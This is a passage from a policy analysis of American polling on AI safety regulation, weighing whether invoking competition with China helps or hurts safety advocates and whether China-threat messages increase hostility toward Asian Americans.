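Safety messages can also leave China out by focusing on the cost of living. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat, in an economy they already believe favors the rich. In its surveys, AI ranked only 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. Majority support for safety measures may have little influence in Congress if few people base their votes on AI, which is a reason to connect it to an issue they do vote on.

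In March 2026 Blue Rose asked 6,594 people to choose between two government priorities. One was helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The other was giving companies incentives to innovate so that America "outcompetes the rest of the world", even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%. The margin was widest among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters (67% to 15%), but Trump voters also chose helping workers, by 50% to 24%.

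The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes innovation, objects to almost everything about Blue Rose's report. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the survey questions false choices because they assume that workers and technology companies can gain only at each other's expense, whereas productivity growth has generally raised living standards. It also accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of a rigged economy, and points out that the report is a guide to Democratic messaging. Blue Rose's sample advertisement claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis.

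ITIF is right to criticize the question that asks people to choose between workers and companies. The option of outcompeting the world comes with the loss of American jobs, so a person who cares a lot about competition might still reject it. ITIF's complaint about priming is weaker, because the 64% who called the economy rigged were answering a separate survey three months earlier, which offered "mostly fair for everyone" as the alternative.

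There is better evidence that the public cares more about workers than about the race with China. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, people rated each priority separately rather than choosing between them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to protect American workers, compared with slightly under half for competing with China. Labow found that the parties gave similar answers on workers. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) also reports that optimism about AI's effect on the economy, productivity and jobs has fallen since 2025.

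Economic messages also pose problems for advocates who need both parties. Blue Rose judged more than 1,000 videos by how much they increased support for Democrats, and found that populist messages about AI did better than other topics. Advocates seeking Republican sponsors would not want an advertisement chosen because it helps Democrats. People who want compensation for lost jobs also do not necessarily want the government to test models for dangerous abilities. Engagious's script dealt with this second problem by opening with jobs and then moving on to the other risks.

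### How the trade-off changes with the wording

Americans usually choose safety over speed by a wide margin when pollsters ask about AI, but most of these questions don't mention China. In March 2025, 62% of voters wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair "even if it slows innovation", while 20% wanted fewer rules, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025). Majorities of both parties chose strict rules.

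Gallup found an even larger majority later that year in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to promote American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

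The preference for safety held in September 2026, just after Trump had rejected a slowdown by citing the American lead over China. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked simply whether people put safety or innovation first. Republicans chose safety by 73% to 18%, and Democrats by 80% to 10%. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure. Either Republicans had not heard his argument or it had not yet changed their priorities. Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of adults would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% would not.

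Losing to China is a more vivid drawback than slower development, but safety also wins in polls that mention it, though not always so easily. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. For Republicans, Swartz reports only that more favored stricter rules than opposed them. A year earlier, Change Research reported that a majority of Republicans chose strict rules when the question did not mention China. This difference is what one would expect if mentioning China reduces Republican support for safety measures, but the surveys were a year apart and their wording differed in other ways.

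A Fox News poll in December 2025 mentioned China and found no sign that doing so reduced support for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of "countries like China". The question gave China as a reason to choose speed, but it didn't tell respondents that the United States would fall behind if they chose care. A person could pick the careful approach and assume that the United States would keep its lead anyway. Swartz's question ruled out that assumption, or at least made it harder to hold.

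In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked voters about the trade-off in two ways. On one question, 75% of each party preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible. On the other, TIME reported, 23% of voters chose outpacing China to gain a decisive advantage. Only 50% chose the alternative of using the American lead to stop any country from building a powerful system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing.

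Public Citizen cites the 75% figure as proof that voters reject competition with China as an excuse, but that question did not name China. Support was barely half on the question that did. Some of the drop probably had nothing to do with China, because stopping every country from building powerful AI is a much more ambitious policy than being careful.

The table gives the results for all voters or adults. The first four questions do not name China and the last three do.

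| Poll | What respondents weighed against safety | For safety (%) | For the alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62 | 20 |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Slower development | 80 | 9 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Innovation | 76 | 12 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86 | 9 |
| TIME, June 2024 | Outpacing China | 50 | 23 |
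| Balara, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80 | About 20 |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority | A minority |

Support for safety varies by 24 points among the questions that don't name China, partly because of their format. Change Research described an alternative whose appeal was innovation and competitiveness, while Quinnipiac asked only whether people supported a requirement. Because other factors cause so much variation, comparing one poll with another can't show how naming China affects support.

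In March 2026, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members fear for their work, commissioned a survey. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. These appear to have been separate questions, and a person could agree with all of them, so the ranking doesn't show which goal people would give up.

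### When the same voters heard about China

A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project comes closer to measuring the effect of mentioning China, because it asked the same people the same question twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% preferred limits and 33% preferred allowing rapid development, so the lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17.

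This is the best evidence that talk of China can lose safety advocates support, but it has several weaknesses. The survey had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, and some respondents may have guessed its purpose. They had also just considered whether Chinese leadership in AI was a greater danger than rapid American development, which was likely to make them reconsider. The published summary doesn't break the change down by party, though Democrats and Republicans were almost level on limits at the start, at 64% and 66%.

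More importantly, the project presented China as a reason to hurry, so the poll shows what may happen when voters hear the argument for speed. The poll would count against the argument for restriction too only if hearing an advocate mention China made voters think of speed on their own. That is plausible, but the poll didn't test it.

Even with China in mind, half of the respondents wanted limits and only a third wanted speed. Most Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey also chose a safety review after being reminded of foreign competition. But mentioning China could shrink a large majority to a small one. That matters most in the Senate, where advocates may have to persuade Republicans from states where support for limits is below the national average.

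### Whether advocates can keep China out of the debate

People who would use the China argument have a good reply, which is that voters want both safety and an American lead in AI. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% of adults wanted to keep the safety rules and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held both views (80 + 79 − 100). Change Research found that 80% of Republicans, 61% of independents and 53% of Democrats thought it was worth trying to preserve the American lead over China. A majority of Republicans also wanted strict rules, so at least three in ten must have wanted both. An advocate who never mentions the lead leaves out a goal that most Republicans share.

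However, people can want to keep technology from China without caring much about a race. In American Compass (2026), only 39% of Democrats said that winning the AI race was very or somewhat important, but half would prohibit all sales of AI chips to China. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 59% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Advocates can therefore ask for these controls as a precaution, as Engagious's script did, without saying that the United States has to win.

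The other part of the reply is that opponents will bring up China whatever advocates do. Swartz notes that Trump, David Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, have all argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. Even good news for safety advocates tends to come with a mention of China. The Program for Public Consultation's press release about support for AI rules in competitive states didn't mention China, but the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* added that some in the industry warn of a disadvantage to China.

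If voters will hear the argument for speed anyway, advocates should plan more around the 50% who favored limits after thinking about China than the 66% who favored them before. They need to know which reply keeps the most support. Engagious tested a script for the other side, and participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy or its claim that AI would solve its own energy problem. But Engagious reports no reaction to a warning that safety rules would help China, which is the argument the president uses. Its pro-safety story has beaten some weak opposing arguments, but nobody yet knows how it would do against the China warning.

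A test of arguments about data centers hints that a message can succeed without mentioning China. Cousens, Smith and Russell (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, presented 1,000 registered voters with the argument that the country should build more data centers to boost the economy, create jobs and "stay competitive with countries like China". They also tested two rebuttals, neither of which mentioned China. The first, which accepted the construction but called for protecting consumers and the environment and making technology companies pay their fair share, had a net rating of +44. The second, which called for slowing or stopping construction, had a net rating of +4. The first apparently did better because it let people keep the benefits they had just heard about, including the competitive ones.

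The equivalent for AI safety would be to say that the United States can build advanced models and test them first. Advocates could say this without describing China as an enemy, and only when someone else raises the subject. The reply would suit a 30-day test much better than a long slowdown, which would give up some of what advocates were promising to keep. To defend a slowdown, they would need an answer for the conservative men in Engagious's groups who asked what would bind China. Most of those men favored a binding agreement, and an advocate who gave that answer would have to mention China.

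## Whether the argument drives Democrats and progressives away

Advocates may lose support among progressives when they mention China, whether they raise it themselves or are answering an opponent. No published experiment has measured this for an AI safety message. In experiments on other subjects, warnings about China have mostly made Democrats more hawkish or left their views unchanged. But those experiments covered Democrats in general, and committed progressives may react differently.

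### Voters, officials and organized progressives

People who worry about "losing progressives" may mean any of three groups. Democratic voters make up nearly half the electorate, and few of them follow AI policy. Democratic officials write bills and vote on them. Organized progressives include campaign groups and many AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Organized progressives are few, but they testify, draft proposals and pressure Democratic officials.

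Organized progressives and academic critics have been the most openly hostile to the China argument. The AI Now Institute charges that it serves technology and defense firms, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that equating AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". These objections are mainly to using China as a reason to develop AI faster. Someone who holds them could wish that a sponsor hadn't cited China and still support the sponsor's bill to test AI models. The published criticism doesn't show how many critics would drop a measure because its supporters used the China argument.

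### Democrats who use the argument themselves

Some Democratic officials make the China argument without prompting from safety advocates. Representative Gregory Meeks, whose bill would restrict chip sales to China, said at a hearing in January 2026 that there seemed to be "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race". According to Mollenkamp, Meeks then accused the Trump administration of "ceding our advantages" by allowing exports of some less advanced AI chips to China.

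Mollenkamp notes that Democrats often use the race to criticize the administration. For Meeks, then, the argument is a way to oppose Trump, which may make it easier for other Democrats to accept. But Meeks was talking about chip exports, so his example doesn't show that Democrats would welcome China as a reason to test American models.

Third Way, a center-left think tank, advises Democrats to talk about China more. In *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, Sagatelova and Guha (2026) report that 69% of the 1,000 registered voters the think tank polled in early May 2026 wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align rather than try to stop it at every turn. The share who had said something similar three years earlier was less than half as large. Voters still trusted Republicans over Democrats to manage relations with China, by four points. Sagatelova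 and Guha think Democrats can close this gap by being "consistently tough on China" about jobs and unfair trade, while treating it as a competitor to beat rather than an enemy.

The memo gives advice on winning a general electorate, so it is not evidence about progressives. It does suggest which versions of the argument Democratic candidates could comfortably use. Voters' main worries about China were cyberattacks and economic dependence, while military alliances in Asia and Chinese human rights abuses came last among their priorities. People in Third Way's focus groups associated cyberattacks with power grids, banks and wireless networks rather than espionage. An advocate could address the worry about cyberattacks by proposing to test AI models for hacking ability or to protect them from theft.

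However, "outperform", the wording Democrats find easiest to accept, may be less useful for safety. The obvious way to outperform a competitor in AI is to build better systems sooner, which is an argument for speed. Calling China an enemy puts off more Democrats, but it leads more naturally to withholding chips and guarding models.

In Democratic politics, talk of the race with China also tends to come with a friendlier attitude to the technology industry. Salon (2026) describes a test of two Democratic messages on AI. The centrist one proposed working with the industry to protect consumers without slowing America in its arms race against China. The populist one called for "strong federal regulation of AI" so that the benefits would not go only to "tech billionaires". Progressives who preferred the populist message might have disliked the mention of China, the partnership with industry, or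 both. The pollsters could not tell which, because the two messages differed on both points.

### What warnings about China do to Democratic voters

In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, Myrick (2021) tested the old idea that a foreign threat brings Americans together. In June 2019 she surveyed 2,500 adults. A fifth of them, the control group, read nothing about China. The others read a summary of a real intelligence assessment, which warned of China's growing military and economic influence, its spying and its ability to launch cyberattacks. Myrick told half of them that the warning came from nonpartisan experts and the other half that it came from the Trump administration. She then asked everyone in the survey how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that China poses a threat to the United States.

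The experts' warning shrank the partisan gap to about a third of its size in the control group. Trump's warning roughly doubled the gap compared with the control group. The gap over whether it would be acceptable to use military force against China also roughly doubled, growing by about nine percentage points.

This supports only half of the asymmetry hypothesis. The gap in threat perception grew because Republicans who read Trump's warning became more worried about China. Democrats who read it were about as worried as Democrats who had read nothing. A message can widen the partisan gap without driving anyone away, so a wider gap after a China message is not in itself evidence for the loss claim.

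*Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the US?* (Yeung and Xu, 2025) repeated the experiment in September 2023 with about 3,300 Democrats and Republicans and added a third messenger, the Biden administration. The warning covered China's military buildup, its theft of information and subsidies to its own companies. The table shows how much each version changed average support for four policies, on a five-point scale, compared with reading no warning. Each Democratic figure is the sum of two coefficients that the study reports separately.

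| Policy | Biden's warning: Democrats | Biden's warning: Republicans | Trump's warning: Democrats | Trump's warning: Republicans | Experts' warning: Democrats | Experts' warning: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More military spending | +0.14 | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.21 | +0.19 | +0.12 |
| Restricting scientific exchange with China | +0.32 | +0.03 | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Reducing trade with China | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.03 |
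| Subsidies for companies in strategic industries | +0.21 | +0.17 | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.14 |

All 24 estimates are positive, although many of the smaller ones could be due to chance. Democrats became more hawkish whoever gave the warning, including Trump. Their average change across the table was 0.22 points, compared with 0.12 for Republicans, perhaps because Republicans already believed more of the warning. The parties came closest to splitting on military spending, where Trump's warning moved Republicans more than Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant.

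The restriction on scientific exchange is the policy most like a chip control, since both are meant to keep knowledge or technology from China. Democrats' support for the restriction rose by 0.32 points after Biden's warning, while Republicans' support barely changed, which is the reverse of what the asymmetry hypothesis predicts.

The last row shows that Democrats were more willing to subsidize American companies in strategic industries after reading about China, especially when the warning came from experts. This result is less reassuring for progressives, since it is roughly what critics of the China argument fear.

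These results don't transfer easily to AI safety. All four policies either put pressure on China or help American companies, and none would restrict an American company as a testing law would. Yeung and Xu think the parties moved together because by 2023 they largely agreed that China was a threat, but since then the share of Democrats who call China an enemy has halved, and Trump is president again. Conditions in 2026 may be closer to those of Myrick's experiment, in which Democrats ignored Trump's warning but did not become less worried about China.

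### Democrats' reactions to a Republican messenger

The clearest drop in Democratic support in these experiments involves Taiwan. *Can Taiwan survive partisanship?* (Nachman 2025) surveyed 1,171 Democrats and 1,156 Republicans. Everyone saw a news headline with a Twitter post declaring solidarity with the people of Taiwan. A random half saw the post attributed to the Democratic Party, and the other half saw it attributed to the Republican Party. Democrats who saw the Republican version supported diplomatic backing for Taiwan less, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.13. Their support for defending Taiwan and for two economic measures did not change significantly, and neither did any of the Republicans' answers.

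Nachman assumed a standard deviation of 1.3 when planning the study, so a drop of 0.19 is about 0.15 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly divided, that would be a loss of about six percentage points, which is large enough for advocates to notice.

But everyone in the study saw a party endorse Taiwan, so there is no baseline for Democrats' support. The Republican post may have lowered their support, or the Democratic post may have raised it. Nachman also left China out of the post to measure support for Taiwan rather than opposition to China. The experiment suggests that Democrats can become less supportive of a cause when they see it as Republican, but it doesn't show that they dislike hearing about China.

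bin Oslan (2025), in *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, found no such reaction. In October 2023, 3,281 American adults read a China warning almost identical to Myrick's. It came from a think tank described as nonpartisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning. They then answered six questions about giving up freedoms or legal protections, for example by banning certain social media platforms in the interest of national security. Compared with the nonpartisan label, the Republican label changed Democrats' answers by at most 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, and never significantly.

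Republicans were more sensitive to the source on that question, and were about 0.4 points less likely to support a politician who wanted to ban platforms when the think tank leaned Democratic. The overall results were mixed, and a think tank is a weaker partisan signal than a president. Because everyone read the warning, the study also did not test whether the warning itself lost support. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that Democrats will object to any warning about China from the right.

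Sponsors from both parties might reduce whatever risk remains. Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us And Them*, found that even a vivid account of a foreign threat did not make Democrats and Republicans less hostile to each other. Hostility did fall when they added that leaders of both parties agreed about the danger. They measured feelings about the other party, not support for a policy, so this is only a hint that Democrats would respond better to the China argument from a bipartisan pair of senators than from a Republican alone.

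### Why climate policy is the closest comparison

In the experiments on China and Taiwan, people mostly judged foreign policies. To test whether the China argument drives progressives away, researchers would need to give a nationalist reason for a cause progressives already support and see whether their support falls. In a draft paper, *Green Protectionism in the Eyes of the Beholder*, Park (2024) did something close to this with climate policy.

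Park told Americans about a bill that would give buyers of electric vehicles a $5,000 tax credit to cut emissions and clean the air. The control group read only that. Five other groups also learned that a vehicle would need at least 45% American-made components to qualify. One of these groups read nothing else. Two also read an argument for the requirement, either that it would create jobs or that it would protect national security. The last two read one of those arguments and were told that every Democrat in Congress had voted for the bill and every Republican against it. The analysis covers about 2,060 people, surveyed in May 2024.

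Environmentalists support the tax credit because of the climate, much as AI safety advocates support testing because of the dangers of AI. In both cases, a nationalist argument might attract people who care less about the cause but make the cause's strongest supporters suspect that the policy now serves another purpose. Park concludes that this happened with the tax credit, and that people with high environmental concern supported it less once it favored American manufacturers.

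The evidence for that conclusion is weak. In the control group, the people most concerned about the environment supported the credit more than the least concerned did. In the other groups, the difference was not statistically significant. But that doesn't establish that the added text changed the difference, and when Park tested for such a change directly, the result was not significant.

The results for Democrats are only a little stronger. Their support was lower in all five groups than in the control group, by between 0.16 and 0.31 points. Only the largest drop was significant, in the group that read the jobs argument and the news of the party-line vote. With five comparisons, the chance of at least one significant result is roughly one in five even if nothing had any effect. The consistent direction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Park compared all five groups with the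 same control group. If the Democrats in that group happened to be unusually supportive of the credit, all the other groups would look less supportive.

The measure of support also produced an odd result. Among Democrats, those more concerned about the environment supported the tax credit less, even in the control group. Yet they expected it to do more for the environment, and Park measured concern partly by asking whether people supported subsidies for clean vehicles. Respondents may have misunderstood the question about overall support, or the data may contain an error. Either would undermine the main finding.

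Even if the drop among Democrats is real, the security argument probably didn't cause it. Support fell by 0.16 points whether Democrats learned only of the American-made requirement or also read that it would protect national security. If anything, they apparently disliked the requirement itself, perhaps because a credit that covers fewer vehicles may do less for the climate.

This limits how far Park's result applies to AI. Adding a paragraph about China to the case for a testing bill doesn't change the tests, so the comparison suggests little or no loss of progressive support. But if advocates changed the bill itself to please China hawks, for instance by exempting military systems from testing, progressives would have a reason to object. The security argument also never mentioned China, only "foreign trade partners" who might cut off supplies of parts such as batteries, so a reader worried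 about xenophobia or war would find much less to object to.

### The nearest experiment on AI

In 2019, GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford, published the closest experiment on AI itself in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the U.S. and China was beginning. Some then read a short article urging heavy American investment to stay ahead of China. Others read that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking.

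People then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and how far they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, possibly on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some advantages. The article about staying ahead changed neither answer much, while the one quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

In GovAI's experiment, a hawkish message did not noticeably reduce support for cooperation with China, including on AI safety. This is mild evidence against the claim that the China argument drives Democrats and progressives away. But GovAI did not report the effects by party, and even the control group had read about an arms race with China. A proposal to cooperate with China is also quite different from a law that binds American companies.

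A proper test would need many more progressives than a typical national survey includes. Suppose 80% of progressives support mandatory testing, and mentioning China lowers that to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, researchers would need about 1,100 progressives in each of two groups. If progressives are 12% of voters, a national survey of 2,000 voters would include about 240.

### How large a loss would cancel the gain

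Even without a measured effect, advocates can calculate how much support they could lose among Democrats and progressives before the argument lowered public support overall. The net change in public support is the sum, across all groups, of each group's share of voters multiplied by the argument's effect on that group.

In a hypothetical electorate, 42% of voters are Republican, 46% are Democratic and 12% are independent. If adding China to a message raises Republican support by five points and doesn't affect independents, it adds 0.42 × 5, or 2.1 points, to overall support. Democratic support would have to fall by 2.1 ÷ 0.46, or about 4.6 points, to cancel that gain. A loss of about six points, as in Nachman's experiment, would more than cancel it.

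The result is very different if only progressives object. Suppose they are 12% of the electorate and other Democrats are 34%. If the other Democrats don't react, support among progressives would have to fall by 17.5 points (2.1 ÷ 0.12) to cancel the gain elsewhere. If the other Democrats become two points more supportive, the figure rises to about 23. That gain is possible, because 37% of Democrats told America's New Majority Project that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to safety than rapid American development. None of the experiments found a loss close to that large, so the China argument probably increases the number of supporters whenever it gains a few points among Republicans.

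However, a count of supporters leaves out how active they are. Imagine 100,000 voters in the same proportions. If the message wins over 5% of the 42,000 Republicans (2,100 people) and loses 10% of the 12,000 progressives (1,200 people), the measure gains 900 supporters. But suppose that one in 50 of the new Republican supporters would ever call a senator about it, compared with one in four of the progressives who left. The campaign then gains 42 callers and loses 300. With these numbers of people, it loses callers overall whenever the departing progressives are more than 1.75 times as likely to call as the new Republicans (2,100 ÷ 1,200).

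Counting calls can also overstate the harm. Many of the 300 lost calls would have gone to Democratic senators who already supported the measure, while some of the 42 new ones would reach Republicans whose votes it needs. An advocate with a secure Democratic majority and no Republican votes might reasonably accept losing the 300 calls to gain the 42.

Organized groups are harder to replace than callers. A few dozen people at these groups may write the amendments, find the witnesses and tell Democratic staff which bills deserve support. The advocates would lose some expertise if these people stopped helping. But if the groups campaigned against the measure as a gift to technology companies or the military, they could give Democratic legislators a reason to vote against it, or to leave it off the agenda once their party controls the agenda in January 2027. A poll of Democratic voters could show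 no drop in support while this was happening.

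## Whether China-threat messages increase hostility toward Asian Americans

Some progressives object to the China argument because they fear that presenting China as a threat leads people to mistrust or mistreat Asian Americans. That would be a serious harm whether or not it lost the argument any votes. Several experiments have found that such messages slightly increase suspicion or resentment, but one carefully designed experiment found no effect.

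### How a threat abroad could become hostility at home

*How China Threat Narratives Feed Anti-Asian Racism and How to Fight Back*, a 2021 report by Justice Is Global, a project of the progressive network People's Action, describes how China-threat messages lead to hostility toward Asian Americans. When a politician or a news story presents China as a threat, Americans extend the threat from the Chinese state to any individual who is of Chinese descent or is "perceived to be so". That comes to include Asian Americans in general, because many Americans can't tell one Asian ethnicity from another. Americans also feel a "sense of license" to express racist sentiments in words and actions.

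The report gives two reasons why people see a threat from China as a threat from people of Chinese descent. Old stereotypes portray them as a single mass without individual wills, so a threat from "China" seems to come from each of them. Some warnings also explicitly include ordinary people. In 2018, FBI Director Christopher Wray told the Senate that Chinese espionage was a "whole-of-society threat" and counted students and academics as part of it.

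Something similar happened when Americans saw Japan as the economic threat. In 1982 two white autoworkers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death with a baseball bat after one of them blamed him for their being out of work. Lee (2022), in *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, points out that it did not matter that Chin wasn't Japanese and didn't work in the auto industry. The case shows that people can blame Asian Americans for a threat they associate with a foreign country, but not how often they do so or how much any message contributes.

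Incident counts don't establish whether China-threat messages increase hostility toward Asian Americans. Stop AAPI Hate, which collects reports of anti-Asian incidents, received 6,603 between March 2020 and March 2021. Zhao, a political scientist at the University of Denver, says hate crimes have intensified since the first Trump administration began describing China as an existential threat. But the pandemic happened in the same years, and the number of reports also depends on how many people have heard of Stop AAPI Hate.

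People's Action argues in its report that "we must distinguish between legitimate criticism and threat inflation" when discussing China. It counts abuses in Xinjiang, the crackdown in Hong Kong and military threats against Taiwan as proper subjects for criticism. Its examples of inflation include a warning by Mike Pompeo, then Trump's secretary of state, that Americans' grandchildren might be "at the mercy of the Chinese Communist Party". In its view, people move from the plausible claim that China threatens American dominance to the implausible claim that China threatens every American.

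An accurate warning can still make people suspicious of their Asian American neighbors. People's Action partly concedes this about espionage, which it considers especially likely to reinforce the stereotype of Chinese people as a single mass. This is a problem for AI safety advocates because the best link between China and safety measures at home is the theft and sabotage of American models, which is a form of espionage.

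The report also criticizes leading Democrats for using hostility to China in 2021 to seek Republican votes for spending on infrastructure, research and jobs, a strategy much like the one safety advocates are considering. According to People's Action, polls showed that such measures could win support in both parties without appealing to hostility to China.

### Suspicion of Chinese Americans

The Diplomat's *Collateral Damage* (2025) describes experiments in which about 2,000 Americans read short accounts of world events. The last account, assigned at random, covered Chinese espionage in the United States, economic rivalry, or the Chinese government's regulation of religion. Participants then rated 18 invented job applicants of various ethnic backgrounds, all born in the United States. Depending on the experiment, the job was marketing analyst, IT specialist at a government contractor, or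 teacher of American history.

People who had read about espionage rated Chinese American applicants lower on traits such as friendliness and trustworthiness for the marketing and IT jobs, but not for the teaching job. Reading about Chinese domestic policy made no difference. The researchers describe the bias as "limited in size and scope". Participants were also rating invented applicants, which is quite different from making decisions about real ones.

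These results fit the distinction that People's Action draws, since a story about hidden agents caused measurable harm and an account of how Beijing governs did not. They are less reassuring about AI, because IT specialist at a government contractor is the closest of the three jobs to work on a model that China might want to steal.

The espionage story also lowered ratings of Russian Americans, but The Diplomat mentions no drop for other Asian American applicants. Suspicion apparently spread to people with ties to another American rival, rather than to Asians in general as the People's Action report would predict.

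A much larger study of immigration had similar results. Stanford FSI's *New Study Reveals Geopolitical Rivalries Shape Attitudes Toward Immigrants* describes an experiment in 22 democracies, in which people chose between invented candidates for permanent residency. They strongly preferred candidates from non-rival countries, even when candidates from a rival country were closer to them in race and culture. Beyond this effect, the researchers found minimal evidence of general hostility to Chinese people or Asians. People evidently hold a rivalry between countries against individuals who have no part in it. But the experiment didn't test whether they treat fellow citizens with ancestry from a rival country the same way.

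*The moral filter of patriotic prejudice* (He and Xie, 2022) compared foreigners with Asian Americans directly. In May 2021, about 4,000 American adults saw a photograph of the same East Asian man, described at random as living in Beijing, Tokyo or New York. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated his trustworthiness at 4.79 if he lived in Beijing, 5.10 in Tokyo and 5.12 in New York. On average, then, Americans distinguished a Chinese man in China from an Asian American.

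The more people saw China as a threat, the less they trusted the man in Beijing. Among the third of respondents least worried about China, trust in him was 0.19 points lower than trust in the man in New York. Among the most worried third, it was 0.54 points lower. But He and Xie only measured this worry and did not try to change it, so prejudice may have caused the worry rather than the other way around.

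In *What Racial Bias Has To Do With War*, Medenica and Ebner found that white Americans who scored high in 2016 on a standard survey measure of resentment toward Black Americans were 20 points more likely than other white Americans to call China a major military threat, after accounting for party, education and ideology. News about China is unlikely to have caused resentment of Black Americans, so some of the link between prejudice and fear of China probably comes from prejudice that people already had.

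### Resentment of Asian Americans in general

Anti-Asian resentment is hostility toward Asian Americans as a group, which is different from disliking the Chinese government. Researchers measure it by asking whether people agree with statements such as "Asian Americans make the job market too competitive".

*Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a study hosted by Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center, found that stories of a Chinese threat increase support for hawkish policies and also increase anti-Asian resentment, especially among Republicans. This finding came from a national survey and a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. They also analyzed CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020 and found that both networks increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Fox more often emphasized threats to the United States, while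 CNN focused more on threats to other countries, international institutions and populations.

It made no difference whether the story described a threat to the United States or to another country. This is evidence against the suggestion by People's Action that criticizing China's military threats against Taiwan is less likely to feed racism than describing China as a danger to Americans. The summary of the Stanford study gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and a small increase in resentment would be much easier to justify than a large one.

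In 2021 Ralston, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, surveyed more than 1,200 Americans, some of whom read that the United States was declining relative to China economically, militarily or in prestige. Those who read about China's military rise scored 4% higher on a scale of resentment toward Asian Americans than a control group that read nothing about decline. Ralston calls the effects modest. None of the texts blamed anyone, and he expects harsher language to do more harm, which is plausible, but his experiment didn't test it.

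Kim (2023), in *The Politicization of COVID-19 and Anti-Asian Racism in the United States*, looked for a similar effect and did not find one. He recruited 2,025 Americans in May 2020 and analyzed the answers of the 1,852 who identified as white, Black or Latino. One group read about sales of pet products, another read how many COVID-19 cases the United States had confirmed, and the third read the same COVID-19 text with a note that the virus came from China.

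Neither text about the virus changed participants' resentment of Asian Americans, their stereotypes, how favorably they viewed Chinese or Asian Americans, or their opinions on racial policies. Republicans reacted no differently from anyone else. Inattention doesn't explain this. More than 86% of participants correctly answered a question about what they had read, and excluding the others didn't change the results.

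Kim's result deserves as much weight as the positive ones. He registered his hypotheses in advance, predicted that the message about China would increase hostility, and reported that it had not. His study had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small.

The study could still have missed a smaller effect. With about 620 people in each group, it had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. An effect of that size might not matter in one conversation but could if millions of people heard the message.

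### Why the experiments disagree

The most likely explanation is the difference in messages. Kim's participants learned where a virus came from, which does not imply that China means any harm. His text also did not increase support for hardline policies toward China, whereas the stories in the Stanford experiment did. If a message doesn't make people more hostile to China, they have no new hostility to extend to Asian Americans. Kim's result is therefore stronger evidence that neutral mentions of China are harmless than that warnings about China are harmless.

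Kim also left out the phrase "Chinese virus" because reactions to it would have been hard to separate from people's opinions of Trump. Ohio State University's *Study Addresses Effects of Calling COVID-19 the ‘Chinese Virus’* (2022) describes an experiment in which people who read the phrase in a news article were more likely to blame China for the pandemic, whatever their party, although the effect was modest.

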